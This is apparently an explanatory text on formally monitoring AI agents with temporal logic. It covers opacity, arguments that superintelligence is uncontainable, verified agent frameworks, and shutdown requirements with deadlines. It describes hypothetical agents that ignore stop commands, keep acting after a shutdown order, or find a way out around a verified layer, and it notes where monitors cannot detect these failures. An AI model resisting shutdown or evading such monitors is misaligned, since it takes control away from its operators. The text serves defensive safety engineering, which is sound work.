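Here ↔ means "if and only if", so any two runs must have emails at the same positions. Runs A and B violate this because only one of them has an email at position 2.

This version may be too strict for an agent built on an LLM. LLMs usually generate text partly at random, so two runs can differ even when they have the same secret. A difference between runs A and B would violate the formula, but it would not prove that the list caused the difference.

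**Opacity** is a weaker requirement that allows such variation. Bollig defines a system as opaque if the observer can never know that a secret event has occurred. Whenever the event has occurred, there must be another possible run that looks the same to the observer so far but does not contain the event. Suppose the secret event is "the agent finds the customer on the list". If A and B are the only runs, an email at position 2 reveals the secret. Suppose there is also a run C, in which the customer is not on the list but the agent still sends the email at position 2. The early email then no longer proves that the customer is on the list, so the agent is opaque. It still violates the strict formula, because runs A and B still differ.

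The account manager can still infer from an email at position 3 that the customer is not on the list. Opacity permits this because it conceals only that the secret event happened. Bollig also defines a two-sided version that also conceals the event's absence, which would suit a secret such as someone's health status.

### What a monitor can do with several runs

*Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) considers a monitor that receives several runs of the same system. The monitor can detect a violation of the strict formula from a single pair of runs, such as A and B, but it can't confirm that the formula holds, because the system may be able to produce runs that the monitor hasn't received.

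The operator also has to obtain run B, because in ordinary use the agent handles each invoice only once, with that day's list. Someone would have to repeat the job on a copy of the data with the customer removed from the list, which is closer to testing than to watching the live system.

Requirements that combine "for every run" with "there is a run" are harder still. Opacity has this pattern. A slightly stronger version of it asks for one secret-free run that looks the same from beginning to end:

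∀π ∃π′ G((email_π ↔ email_π′) ∧ ¬secret_π′)

No finite set of observations can settle whether a system satisfies this formula. However many runs the monitor has seen, and however long they are, they might come from a system that can produce every sequence of events, so that each run has a counterpart without the secret event. They might also come from a system in which every run eventually contains the secret event, so that no run has such a counterpart.

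This is a case of a general theorem by Stucki and colleagues about formulas of the form ∀π ∃π′ G F, where F compares the two runs one position at a time. Such a formula is unmonitorable exactly when some event does not match itself under F and every event has at least one possible match. In the opacity formula, an event that contains the secret does not match itself, because the second run must be free of secrets, but it does match an event with the same visible email and no secret. If an event had no possible match, a monitor could report a violation as soon as that event occurred.

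The result holds only if the monitor has no information about the system. Stucki and colleagues therefore propose "gray-box" monitoring, in which a program analyses the system's code while the monitor observes its runs. They tested the idea on a privacy rule called data minimisation, which requires a program to collect only data that it uses. The monitor gathers candidate runs, and an automated reasoning tool determines whether the rest of the requirement can hold for them. Any definite verdict is sound, but the monitor may not reach one if the analysis is too imprecise. For an LLM agent, engineers could analyse the ordinary software around the model in this way, but they have no comparable analysis of the model itself.

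Restricting which runs count also makes the problem easier. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes monitors that read a fixed number of runs in parallel from monitors that read an unlimited number one after another. With a fixed number, a monitor can refute "some other run looks the same" once every other run has differed from the first. But that verdict covers only the chosen runs, whereas a leak depends on what the observer can infer from everything the agent might have done. Deciding whether a HyperLTL formula is monitorable is PSPACE-complete in the parallel setting. The paper shows the same for an unlimited sequence of runs when the formula doesn't mix universal and existential quantifiers.

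If engineers have a finite-state model of the whole system, they can check opacity before deployment. Bollig proves that this problem is also PSPACE-complete.

### The argument that containment is incomputable

Some researchers have argued that containment faces a deeper obstacle than the limits of observation. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) use Turing's halting problem to derive an impossibility result for containing superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human.

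1. A machine is containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting on the world whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise.
2. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that takes any program R and input D and determines in finite time whether running R on D would harm humans. The procedure must not cause harm itself, so it can't simply let the program loose and see what happens.
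3. For any program T and input I, a programmer can write a second program, HaltHarm. It first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world. If T finishes, HaltHarm then does something harmful.
4. HaltHarm harms humans if and only if T halts on I. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T halts.
5. Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.
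6. A superintelligence could simulate any program, its input could be as complex as the state of the world, and at least one harmful action would be open to it. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the problem of containing it is incomputable.

The first five steps are sound, but they rule out only a single procedure that gives the right answer in advance for every possible program. They don't show that any particular program is beyond analysis. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that humans cannot fully control advanced AI, but grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe can be verified from its source code. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for highly restricted programs, but argue that a superintelligence restricted in this way could not help with problems such as epidemics and climate change.

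The definition in step 1 also makes containment harder than an operator may need it to be, because it requires the strategy to allow everything harmless. A strategy that keeps the machine switched off prevents all the harm the machine could do, but it doesn't meet this definition. Neither does one that blocks every harmful action and mistakenly blocks some harmless ones. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out cautious containment, though Alfonseca and colleagues consider the resulting loss of usefulness serious.

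Step 6 is the weakest. The proof needs a machine that behaves like HaltHarm for every T and I, which means running whatever program the input describes and then causing harm if that program halts. A general-purpose computer that executes any code it receives does behave this way, but a superintelligence might not, even if it could simulate any program.

A monitor for G ¬cross avoids the problem because it detects crossings rather than predicting them. Suppose the invoice agent ran HaltHarm and the harmful action required contact with a machine outside the network. The monitor would report the crossing if it happened, without having to determine whether T halts. However, it gives no advance warning and covers only the boundary that the operator has defined. Logs don't record harm as such, and an email to a colleague that contains false figures may do a great deal of harm without crossing that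 boundary.

### Proving the layer around the model

The halting argument concerns arbitrary programs, but the software that turns a model's output into actions, called an agentic framework, need not be arbitrary. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proposes proving properties of this framework instead of analysing the model. If the framework blocks every forbidden action, containment doesn't depend on why the model produced a given output.

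To prove this, Moon and Varshney represent the model as a procedure with no content that may return any action the interface can express. They write their proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The checker must then establish that the layer behaves correctly for every possible return value. The proofs cover a well-behaved model, a deceptive one and one running HaltHarm, since each can only produce a sequence of actions.

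The proof compares an abstract specification of the layer, which satisfies the safety policy for every sequence of actions, with a more detailed model of how the layer operates. The two start in matching states. Dafny checks that every step of the detailed model corresponds to a step of the specification and leaves the two in matching states. It also checks that the detailed model's step complies with the policy if the specification's step does. By induction, every step of every run of the detailed model complies.

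Moon and Varshney carried this out for PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. They proved that:

- the agent can read files only inside its assigned workspace;
- it can call only tools on an approved list;
- it can't take more than a set number of steps.

LLMs wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them. The researchers ran this process four times on two example agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted all the final proofs, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the software.

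The proof can confirm requirements like these, which a monitor can't do. If the invoice agent's layer provably refused every contact with an outside machine, the operator could treat G ¬cross as settled before the first event. But this assumes what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, meaning that every outside effect available to the agent must pass through the verified layer. The theorem doesn't cover a direct network connection or an operating system fault that gives the agent another way out. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend also running the agent inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the software can reach.

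The interface also has to be narrow. If one of the permitted actions is "run any command on this computer", a proof that the agent takes only permitted actions guarantees very little. The policy concerns individual actions and states, so it doesn't cover whether an email is truthful. The formal model also doesn't represent timing, so the invoice agent could still reveal the confidential list by sending some reminders early.

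Moon and Varshney also found that a valid proof can establish less than its readers suppose. In one experiment, they let the LLMs see the framework's code while writing the specification. Moon and Varshney's template didn't fit the document-retrieval agent, and the LLMs left one of its fields empty. The safety condition on that field then held automatically, because the field contained nothing that could violate it. Dafny accepted the proof, and so did three additional checks for weak specifications. The proof resembles the monitor for GF p ∧ G ¬cross, which appears to cover two requirements but checks only one.

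A monitor is still useful alongside such a proof because it can watch for violations of the proof's assumption that every outside effect passes through the layer. This assumption is itself a safety property. The company could compare the connections logged at the edge of its network with the actions logged by the layer. If both logs are complete, an outgoing connection from the agent's machine with no matching action would show that the agent had found another way out. Finding no such connection for a year would not prove that no other way out exists.

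## Halting and shutdown requirements

Philosophers who discuss shutting down AI systems rarely mention a time limit. In Elliott Thornley's formulation, agents must "shut down when a shutdown button is pressed". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) extends this to any shutdown request. "When" could mean at the next step or at some later time, and neither formulation specifies what the agent may do before it shuts down. An engineer has to settle both points before building a monitor.

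The table below lists five ways to require a halt or an end to outside effects, and a requirement about heartbeats. A heartbeat is a short message a program sends at intervals to show it is still running.

| Formula | What it requires | Class | Can a monitor confirm it? | Can a monitor refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F halted | The agent halts at some point | co-safety and liveness | yes, at the first halt | never |
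| G(stop → X halted) | The agent is halted one position after every stop command | safety | never | yes, every violation |
| G(stop → F halted) | A halt eventually follows every stop command | liveness | never | never |
| G(stop → G ¬act) | The agent never acts again after a stop command | safety | never | yes, every violation |
| G(stop → (¬act U halted)) | After every stop command the agent halts, and it does not act before then | none of the three | never | only if the agent acts before halting |
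| GF heartbeat | Heartbeats keep coming forever | liveness | never | never |

An agent that runs forever violates F halted, but no log can prove that it will never halt. Analyzing the code sometimes can, because some loops provably never end. LLMs cannot yet reliably supply such proofs. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) reports that they are often very good at predicting whether a program terminates, but frequently fail to produce evidence of an endless run that a checking tool accepts.

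The monitor's "?" for GF heartbeat is misleading because it suggests that an answer may still come. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) adds a fourth verdict, "give up", for prefixes that no further observation can settle. In one example, a rover must keep returning to inspect a tank in a nuclear facility. This requirement has the same form as GF heartbeat, and its monitor returns "give up" before the first event. The operator then knows to rewrite the requirement, and the rover can use the monitor's memory and computing time for something else.

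### Why no prefix settles the shutdown requirement

A monitor for G(stop → F halted) would also give up before the first event. To prove this, take any prefix u and continue it in two ways:

- **The agent is halted at every later position.** Every stop command in u now has a halt after it, and no new command arrives, so the trace satisfies the requirement.
- **The operator gives one more stop command, and then nothing happens, forever.** No halt follows that command, so the trace violates the requirement.

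Every prefix u can be extended to satisfy the requirement or to violate it, so every prefix is inconclusive, even after the agent has obeyed or ignored a thousand commands. *Monitorability Under Assumptions* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2020) uses the term "zero monitoring information" for properties like this one, where both the property and its negation are liveness properties. A program that printed "?" at every event without reading it would be a correct monitor for the shutdown requirement, and no correct monitor could do better.

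### The part of a shutdown that a monitor can check

The fifth formula in the table, G(stop → (¬act U halted)), is more useful because it also restricts what the agent does between the command and the halt. Like ¬cross U halted earlier, ¬act U halted means the same as its W version together with F halted. The whole requirement therefore splits in two:

G(stop → (¬act U halted)) = G(stop → (¬act W halted)) ∧ G(stop → F halted)

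The W formula is a safety property because any run that violates it contains a stop command and a later act with no halt in between, and the prefix ending with that act is bad. The F formula is the plain shutdown requirement, which no monitor can refute. If a prefix has not yet violated the W formula, the agent can still satisfy both formulas by halting for good, so a monitor for the W formula alone reports every violation of the combined requirement that any monitor could report.

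On the invoice trace, the operator gives the command at position 6 and the agent sends another email at position 7. The monitor outputs "false" at that point, and the halt at position 9 cannot change the verdict. If the agent had instead written notes to itself forever, it would have violated only the F formula, and the monitor's verdict would have stayed inconclusive.

This may be acceptable to an operator who mainly fears outside effects. The agent can keep running after the command, but its first act will trigger a report. However, the agent still uses computing time and keeps its passwords, and the monitor works only if the log records every outside effect as an act.

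G(stop → G ¬act) is also a safety property, and the email at position 7 violates it too. If the company restarts the agent on Monday, the agent's first email violates G(stop → G ¬act) because the old stop command still applies, whereas the W formula allows that email. But the W formula would also allow an agent to halt for a single position, restart itself and keep acting, so the company would need a separate rule about who may restart the agent.

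### If a halt is permanent

In every formula so far, the agent might start again after a halt. Suppose the operator can rule this out, perhaps because the company deletes each agent after it shuts down. The assumption is G(halted → G halted): once halted, the agent is halted at every later position. Under this assumption,

G(stop → F halted) is equivalent to G ¬stop ∨ F halted.

In words, either no stop command ever arrives or the agent halts at some point. The derivation has four steps.

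1. Take a trace that satisfies G(stop → F halted). If it contains no stop command, it satisfies G ¬stop. If it contains one, a halt follows, so it satisfies F halted. This direction doesn't need the assumption.
2. For the other direction, take a trace that satisfies G ¬stop. There is no command to obey, so it satisfies the shutdown requirement.
3. Now take a trace that satisfies F halted, and let n be the position of the first halt. That halt answers any stop command at or before n.
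4. By the assumption, the agent is still halted at every position after n. A stop command that arrives later finds it already halted. F includes the present position, so this counts as an answer.

A technique called formula progression shows how this changes the monitor's work. After each event, the monitor rewrites the requirement into whatever the rest of the run still has to satisfy. It can give a verdict once this remainder is trivially true or false. Amjad and colleagues prove that this method gives exactly the verdicts of LTL3, provided that the monitor detects every trivial formula. The method works as follows on the invoice trace.

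| Positions | Event that matters | What remains if the agent may restart | What remains if a halt is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | none | G(stop → F halted) | G ¬stop ∨ F halted |
| 6–8 | stop, at 6 | F halted ∧ G(stop → F halted) | F halted |
| 9–10 | halted, from 9 | G(stop → F halted) | true |

If the agent may restart, the halt at position 9 only returns the monitor to its initial state. If the halt is permanent, the monitor outputs "true".

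However, the monitor still can't report a failed shutdown, because an agent that is still running could always halt at the next position.

Whether the requirement is now monitorable depends on the definition. G ¬stop ∨ F halted has the form F p ∨ G r, where p is "halted" and r is "no stop command". Like that formula, it is monitorable in the sense of Pnueli and Zaks but neither violation-monitorable nor satisfaction-monitorable. Once an operator has given a stop command, only F halted remains to be satisfied, and the monitor will confirm every successful shutdown.

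The other formulas also change if the operator can assume that a halted agent neither acts nor sends heartbeats.

| Formula | Effect of a halt on the verdict | Violations that a monitor still misses |
|---|---|---|
| F halted | confirms it | the agent never halts |
| G(stop → X halted) | confirms it, unless already violated | none |
| G(stop → F halted) | confirms it | the agent ignores a command forever |
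| G(stop → G ¬act) | confirms it, unless already violated | none |
| G(stop → (¬act U halted)) | confirms it, unless already violated | the agent runs on forever without acting |
| GF heartbeat | refutes it | heartbeats end although the agent never halts |

In the last row, the assumption makes GF heartbeat monitorable but not useful. When the agent shuts down properly, the monitor reports that heartbeats have ended, although no warning is needed. If the agent freezes without halting, the monitor reports nothing.

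Allowing restarts removes all of these gains for the shutdown requirement. Suppose the operator knows only that a halted agent stays halted until someone restarts it. After any prefix, someone could restart the agent, give a stop command and wait forever for a halt, so every prefix is inconclusive again. A limit on restarts would help a little. If the company allows three, the halt after the third restart is final and confirms the requirement.

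A better remedy is to number the agent's sessions and monitor each one separately. A restart begins a new session, so the old session's halt is permanent and its monitor can output "true". The company can confirm that it shut down session 12, but not that it will be able to shut down every future session.

### Monitorability under assumptions

Henzinger and Saraç developed this reasoning into a general theory. An assumption A is a set of traces, and the monitor may ignore every trace outside it. A requirement is **monitorable under A** if every prefix of a trace in A has a finite continuation, also within A, after which the remaining traces in A either all satisfy the requirement or all violate it. Safety and co-safety can also be defined relative to A. A property is safe relative to A if every trace in A that violates it has a prefix after which no trace in A satisfies it.

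Their theorem states that, for every assumption A, any Boolean combination of properties that are safe or co-safe relative to A is monitorable under A. Under the permanent-halt assumption, the shutdown requirement is equivalent to the disjunction of G ¬stop and F halted. G ¬stop is a safety property and F halted is a co-safety property, and both remain so under any assumption, so the shutdown requirement is monitorable under the permanent-halt assumption.

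One of their examples leads to the opposite verdict, "false". It uses the requirement that an acknowledgement must follow every request, which has the same form as the shutdown requirement. They assume that if a second request arrives before the first is acknowledged, no acknowledgement will ever come again. Under this assumption, two requests in a row establish a violation.

For the invoice agent, the assumption would be that an agent that hasn't halted by the time a second stop command arrives never will. An operator could then force a verdict by repeating the command, much as people do in practice. But the assumption is doubtful, because an agent in the middle of a slow database query may not react to two commands and then halt when the query finishes. In Summer Yue's case, the monitor would have reported a failure at her second unanswered message. That alarm would have been useful, but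 the verdict would have been wrong if stopping the agent at her computer counts as a halt.

Henzinger and Saraç show how to construct a suitable assumption for any property, but the constructions are useless for properties with zero monitoring information. Applied to the shutdown requirement, their method for making a property safe produces the assumption that the agent obeys every stop command, which is what the monitor was supposed to check. Their method for making it co-safe produces the assumption that the agent disobeys. A useful assumption has to come from knowledge of the system.

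More knowledge can also make a requirement unmonitorable. The monitor for GF heartbeat ∧ G ¬cross reacts only to crossings. If a proof shows that the agent can't cross its boundary, only GF heartbeat remains, and the requirement is no longer monitorable. Henzinger and Saraç give a similar example. The operator loses nothing of value here, because the proof has already settled the only part the monitor could check.

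Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, show how a monitor can use a detailed model of a system as its assumption. Their example is a water heater that must eventually reach 100 degrees whenever someone switches it on. This is another requirement of the same form as G(stop → F halted). According to the model:

- the water warms by 10 to 20 degrees per step while the heater is on, and cools by the same amounts while it is off;
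- once on, the heater stays on unless it has a fault;
- a fault is permanent and keeps the heater off.

The monitor observes only the temperature and the switch. Suppose someone switches the heater on, and the temperature rises from 0 to 20 degrees, then falls to 10. The fall means the heater has gone off, which only a fault can explain. Since the fault is permanent, the water will never reach 100 degrees, and the monitor can report a violation. Without the model, the monitor's verdict would have stayed inconclusive forever.

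A monitor can confirm a shutdown when the halt is permanent, and it could report a failed shutdown when a permanent fault makes halting impossible. Suppose the invoice agent can halt only through a small program that receives stop commands, and this program never recovers from a crash. If the log shows that the program crashed and a stop command was then sent while the agent was running, the monitor can output "false" at once.

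### When an assumption is false

Each of these verdicts depends on its assumption, so Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta call them "conditionally true" and "conditionally false". They also use the verdict **out-of-model** for a prefix that is not the start of any trace the assumption allows.

Suppose the monitor for the invoice agent assumes that halts are permanent and outputs "true" at position 9. At position 11, someone restarts the agent and it sends an email. This sequence is impossible if halts are permanent, so the verdict changes to out-of-model. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a "true" or "false" verdict can change only to out-of-model, and only when the observations no longer fit the assumption.

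The operator learns about the false assumption only if the monitor is still reading events. Amjad and colleagues point out that a monitor can ordinarily stop once it reaches a definite verdict, because no later event can change it. A monitor that relies on an assumption should keep reading events. If the company switches off its monitor at position 9, or if the logging software shuts down with the agent, the verdict will remain "true" no matter how many emails the restarted agent sends.

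Some assumptions can be false without any finite log showing it. "Every tool call eventually returns" is a liveness property, so every finite log is compatible with it, even one in which a call has been pending for a year. A monitor that relied on it would never output out-of-model. The assumptions that Henzinger and Saraç construct to make a property safe or co-safe are also liveness properties, so they have the same weakness. An operator who can choose should prefer assumptions that are safety properties, such as "a halt is permanent", because every violation shows up in a finite log.

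### The proposal that AI systems must halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers guarantee halting from the start. It first uses a version of the halting argument to show that no verifier can determine, for every possible AI system, whether all its outputs are acceptable, even given a "judge" function that determines whether any single output is. If such a verifier existed, someone could write a system that runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts. This is a case of Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can answer a non-trivial question about what a program computes for every program.

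This argument, like the containment argument of Alfonseca and colleagues, concerns arbitrary programs and leaves open what engineers can prove about particular ones. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. The Centre grants that an AI system might still be too complex to predict in practice.

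Melo and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend building AI from parts and operations with proven properties. Halting matters to them because a model that never halts gives a judge no output to evaluate. If a model always halts, a filter can pass each output to the judge and replace any that the judge rejects with a harmless default. If the inputs also have a fixed length of L bits, someone could in principle check the model on all 2^L of them.

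A single pass through a neural network always halts, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic. An LLM generates text in a loop, one token at a time, and in practice developers force the loop to end after a fixed number of tokens. An agent puts another loop around the model, which can remove the guarantee of halting. Melo and colleagues therefore require that the whole system reach a terminal state in a finite number of steps and never leave it, which is F halted together with the permanent-halt assumption. They suggest a counter for the entire system, or an internal parameter that eventually makes the model output only its final state.

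They also suggest subtracting from the system's reward a penalty that grows with running time until it exceeds any possible reward. This proposal is much weaker than the counter because it works only if the system pursues the objective its designers specified. Ensuring that it does is the "inner alignment" problem that the paper is meant to address.

Guaranteed halting also achieves less than the paper's title suggests. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't make a system aligned. They claim only that it makes alignment decidable, and even that requires a limit on the inputs. For example, a program could read a number n, run another program T for n steps, and misbehave if T has finished by then. It would halt on every input, but determining whether it ever misbehaves would mean determining whether T halts.

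Melo and colleagues argue that checking a real computer would take a much larger one, even if finite memory makes every question about it decidable in principle. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, adds that no algorithm can certify that highly expressive AI systems will behave safely across all finite hardware configurations.

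The more serious objection for an operator is that "a finite number of steps" could be any number. A system that halts after a billion years meets the constraint, so a monitor could never report that a running system had violated it. Melo and colleagues recognise that the number has to be manageable and give 2^80 steps as an example, which would take about 38 million years at a billion steps per second.

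### Why a step limit makes halting checkable

The difficulty disappears if the requirement names the number. Let F≤N halted mean that the agent is halted now or at one of the next N positions. Written out in full, it is a finite list of alternatives:

halted ∨ X halted ∨ XX halted ∨ … ∨ X^N halted

A run that violates F halted has no bad prefix, because the agent might still halt at a later position. If the agent has not halted in the first N + 1 positions, however, that prefix is already bad for F≤N halted, which makes the bounded requirement a safety property. It is also a co-safety property, since the halt itself produces a good prefix, so a monitor will reach a verdict on every run by position N + 1.

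Developers can also build the limit into the agent's software, so that the loop ends whether or not the model has finished. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proves such a guarantee for a loop in which an LLM agent revises a draft. A counter goes up by one each round, and an unconditional rule ends the loop when the counter reaches the maximum. The loop therefore can't exceed the maximum number of rounds, even if an adversary chooses the drafts. The proof needs no information about the model, and it avoids the halting problem because enforcing the limit doesn't require predicting whether the agent would stop on its own. McCann (2026), in *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures*, used a proof checker to prove that a gate that inspects only individual actions cannot determine whether a program will halt.

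A limit on rounds guarantees a halt only if every round ends. If the agent calls a tool that never responds, the counter stays where it is. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a design by Wei that deals with this by giving each task a time limit as well as a limit on retries. The agent's work forms a fixed plan of tasks without cycles, and the software runs them one at a time. If task v has a time limit of τ_v and may be retried b_v times, the whole plan takes at most

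Σ τ_v(b_v + 1).

Three tasks, each with a 60-second limit and two retries (three attempts in total), would finish within 3 × 60 × 3 = 540 seconds, or nine minutes. The proof assumes "terminal stability", meaning that a task never leaves a final state. This is the permanent-halt assumption applied to each task. Wei's design has not been implemented yet.

Wei surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and found that 42 used some variant of an unstructured loop, in which the model keeps choosing the next step. Such a loop can still have a step limit. *λ_A* (2026), which analyses 663 agent configurations from GitHub, found 86 that set a maximum number of iterations. Other configurations end the run when a particular phrase appears in the model's output, but this doesn't guarantee that the run will end, because the model might never produce the phrase. The paper's checking tool flags loops that have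 neither a way to finish nor a limit as a genuine risk of running forever.

A step limit makes halting checkable, but an agent can halt at the limit without obeying a stop command. Suppose the invoice agent halts permanently after a million steps. An operator gives a stop command at step 10, and the agent ignores it and keeps sending emails until it reaches the limit. The agent has satisfied G(stop → F halted) because it halted after the command, even though it would have halted at the same step without the command. A limit that tests obedience has to count steps from the stop command.

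## Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

To count from the stop command, an operator can write the limit into the shutdown requirement:

G(stop → F≤k halted)

This is a **bounded response** requirement. Whenever a stop command occurs, the agent must be halted at that position or one of the next k. F≤k halted, like the earlier F≤N halted, stands for a finite list of alternatives, from "halted" to "X^k halted". On the invoice trace, the stop command occurs at position 6 and the halt at position 9, so the agent meets the deadline for k = 3 but misses it for k = 2.

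### What a monitor gains

The bounded requirement is a safety property because every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. Such a trace contains a stop command at some position n and no halt from position n through n + k. Every continuation of the prefix ending at position n + k contains the same command and the same positions without a halt, so it also violates the requirement.

The bounded requirement also implies the original one, because an agent that always halts within k positions of a stop command eventually halts after every stop command. The reverse is not true. An agent that halts k + 1 positions after a command violates the bounded requirement but may still satisfy the original. A "false" verdict therefore shows only that the agent missed the deadline, which is one drawback of the rewriting.

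The deadline also limits how long the operator waits for a report. A violation-monitorable requirement guarantees a report after finitely many events, but that number may have no upper limit. Bollig similarly describes a system in which an observer always learns that a hidden error has occurred, but this can take any number of steps. With bounded response, the monitor reports an ignored command k positions after the command.

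A monitor still can't confirm the requirement for all time, because the agent could always ignore the next command past its deadline.

If halts are permanent, however, the monitor needs only one stop command to reach a verdict. It outputs "true" if the agent halts by the deadline and "false" if it doesn't. Under the same assumption but without a deadline, the monitor could confirm a successful shutdown but not report a failed one. With the deadline, a company that monitors each session separately can get a definite answer for every session that includes a stop command.

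The deadline also turns the stricter requirement, which forbids outside effects between the command and the halt, into a safety property. The formula G(stop → (¬act U≤k halted)) requires the agent to halt within k positions of the command and not to act before then. A monitor for it reports whichever failure comes first. On the invoice trace with k = 3, the monitor outputs "false" at position 7 because of the second reminder, even though the agent halts on time at position 9.

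### A monitor with one counter

A monitor for G(stop → F≤k halted) needs only one counter, which measures how long the oldest unanswered stop command has been waiting. The counter starts switched off. At each position, the monitor does the following:

1. If the agent is halted, switch the counter off.
2. Otherwise, if the counter is on, add 1 to it.
3. Otherwise, if there is a stop command, switch the counter on and set it to 0.
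4. If the counter is on and equals k, output "false" from now on. Otherwise, output "inconclusive".

The monitor can ignore any command that arrives while an older one is waiting. If the agent halts by the older command's deadline, it also meets the newer command's later deadline. If it doesn't, it has violated the requirement regardless of the newer command.

Lepri, Ölveczky and Ábrahám (2010), in *Model Checking Classes of Metric LTL Properties of Object-Oriented Real-Time Maude Specifications*, use the same rules for a clock that measures time instead of steps. They add the clock to a model of a system, and a tool searches the model's possible runs for one in which the clock exceeds the limit. They prove that, as long as time keeps advancing, such a run exists exactly when the model can violate the requirement. In one of their models, a network of medical devices, a ventilator should never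 pause for more than two seconds at a time. The search found a counterexample to a bounded response requirement in this model, even though the model has infinitely many reachable states.

The table below shows the counter running with k = 3 on a new trace, in which someone restarts the agent after its first halt. The fourth column shows formula progression on the same trace, where R stands for the whole requirement, G(stop → F≤3 halted).

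| Position | Event | Counter | What remains of the requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop | 0 | F≤2 halted ∧ R | inconclusive |
| 2 | act | 1 | F≤1 halted ∧ R | inconclusive |
| 3 | halted | off | R | inconclusive |
| 4 | none (the agent is running again) | off | R | inconclusive |
| 5 | stop | 0 | F≤2 halted ∧ R | inconclusive |
| 6 | act | 1 | F≤1 halted ∧ R | inconclusive |
| 7 | stop | 2 | F≤0 halted ∧ R | inconclusive |
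| 8 | act | 3 | false | false |

Rewriting turns F≤m halted into "true" if the agent is halted. If it isn't, the formula becomes "false" when m is 0, and otherwise F≤(m−1) halted, because the deadline is one position closer. R always remains, because it applies to every later position.

At position 7, these rules produce two deadlines, F≤0 halted from the command at position 5 and F≤2 halted from the second command. An agent that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one, so the monitor can drop F≤2 halted. The counter gets the same result by ignoring the second command.

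Formula progression works for any LTL formula, but it depends on such simplifications. Amjad and colleagues note that repeated rewriting can make a formula exponentially larger. Simplifying after every event usually keeps its size manageable, though some formulas still grow exponentially. Simplification also affects the verdicts. When the awaited event arrives, the raw rules turn F halted into "true ∨ (true ∧ F halted)", and a program that doesn't simplify this to "true" won't report the success.

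The counter avoids both problems because it is built for one kind of requirement. It has k + 2 states: off, the numbers from 0 to k − 1, and "false". For k = 1,000,000, it fits in 20 bits, while the written-out formula has more than a million alternatives.

The monitor needs more than one counter if a halt satisfies only some of the commands. Suppose the company runs agents A and B, again with k = 3. The operator sends a stop command to A at position 1 and to B at position 2. A halts at position 3, but B keeps running. A shared counter would switch off at position 3 and never report B. With one counter per agent, B's counter reaches 3 at position 5 and the monitor reports the failure. The memory needed grows with the number of agents, not with the number of commands. If the operator wants a separate receipt for every numbered command, the monitor has to track each outstanding command.

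### Requirements without an open-ended "eventually"

Alessandro Cimatti, Luca Geatti and colleagues designed a language for such requirements called extended bounded response LTL. Its formulas can combine deadlines freely and put "always" in front of them, but they can't contain an "eventually" without a deadline. Every formula is therefore a safety property, so an engineer knows without further testing that a monitor can detect every violation.

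The language was designed for synthesis, in which a tool constructs a program from its requirements. Synthesis and monitoring both need a deterministic automaton for the requirement. Such an automaton can have an enormous number of states, but a tool can translate formulas in the language into variables and update rules without listing the states, much as the counter replaces k + 2 separate states. With added operators for the past, the language can express every safety property that LTL can.

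A deadline is not always necessary. Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011) consider a coffee machine with an emergency shutdown button. Whenever a user asks for coffee, the machine must either signal a failure at once or eventually brew. Whenever someone presses the button, the machine must stop brewing immediately and permanently. The first rule sets no deadline for brewing, so the two rules together are not a safety property in the usual sense.

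But the machine doesn't control the buttons. If it accepts an order and someone then presses the emergency button before it brews, it can no longer satisfy both rules. To satisfy both in all circumstances, the machine must answer every order with an immediate failure signal, and a monitor can check that requirement. Ehlers and Finkbeiner call requirements like this pair "reactive safety" properties, and suggest that tools warn developers about them because they may reveal a mistake in the specification.

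The same reasoning doesn't help with G(stop → F halted). Nothing the operator does can prevent the agent from halting later, so an agent that delays can still satisfy the formula, and the operator has to supply the deadline.

### Seconds instead of steps

Operators usually care more about how long a halt takes than how many steps it takes. The invoice agent's three steps between its stop command and its halt could take a second, or more than an hour if the agent has to wait that long for the database. In the OpenAI incident of September 2026, staff ended the run about two and a half hours after the alert. If the agent had been required to halt within ten minutes of the alert, a monitor could have reported the failure more than two hours before staff ended the run.

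Metric temporal logic (MTL), which Ron Koymans introduced in 1990, extends LTL with time intervals. Each event in a trace now has a timestamp, and timestamps never decrease. F_[0,30] halted means that the agent is halted at some event between 0 and 30 seconds from now, so the shutdown requirement becomes

G(stop → F_[0,30] halted).

The basic operator is U ("until") with an interval. The formula ¬act U_[0,30] halted requires a halt within 30 seconds and no act before it. The interval can also have no upper limit, and the operator then means the same as in LTL.

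Amara and colleagues prove that bounded response is violation-monitorable but not satisfaction-monitorable, which matches the result for steps.

They also give a rule that classifies many MTL formulas by their form alone. It works as follows:

1. Rewrite the formula using only "not", "and" and U. For example, F p becomes "true U p", and G p becomes ¬(true U ¬p).
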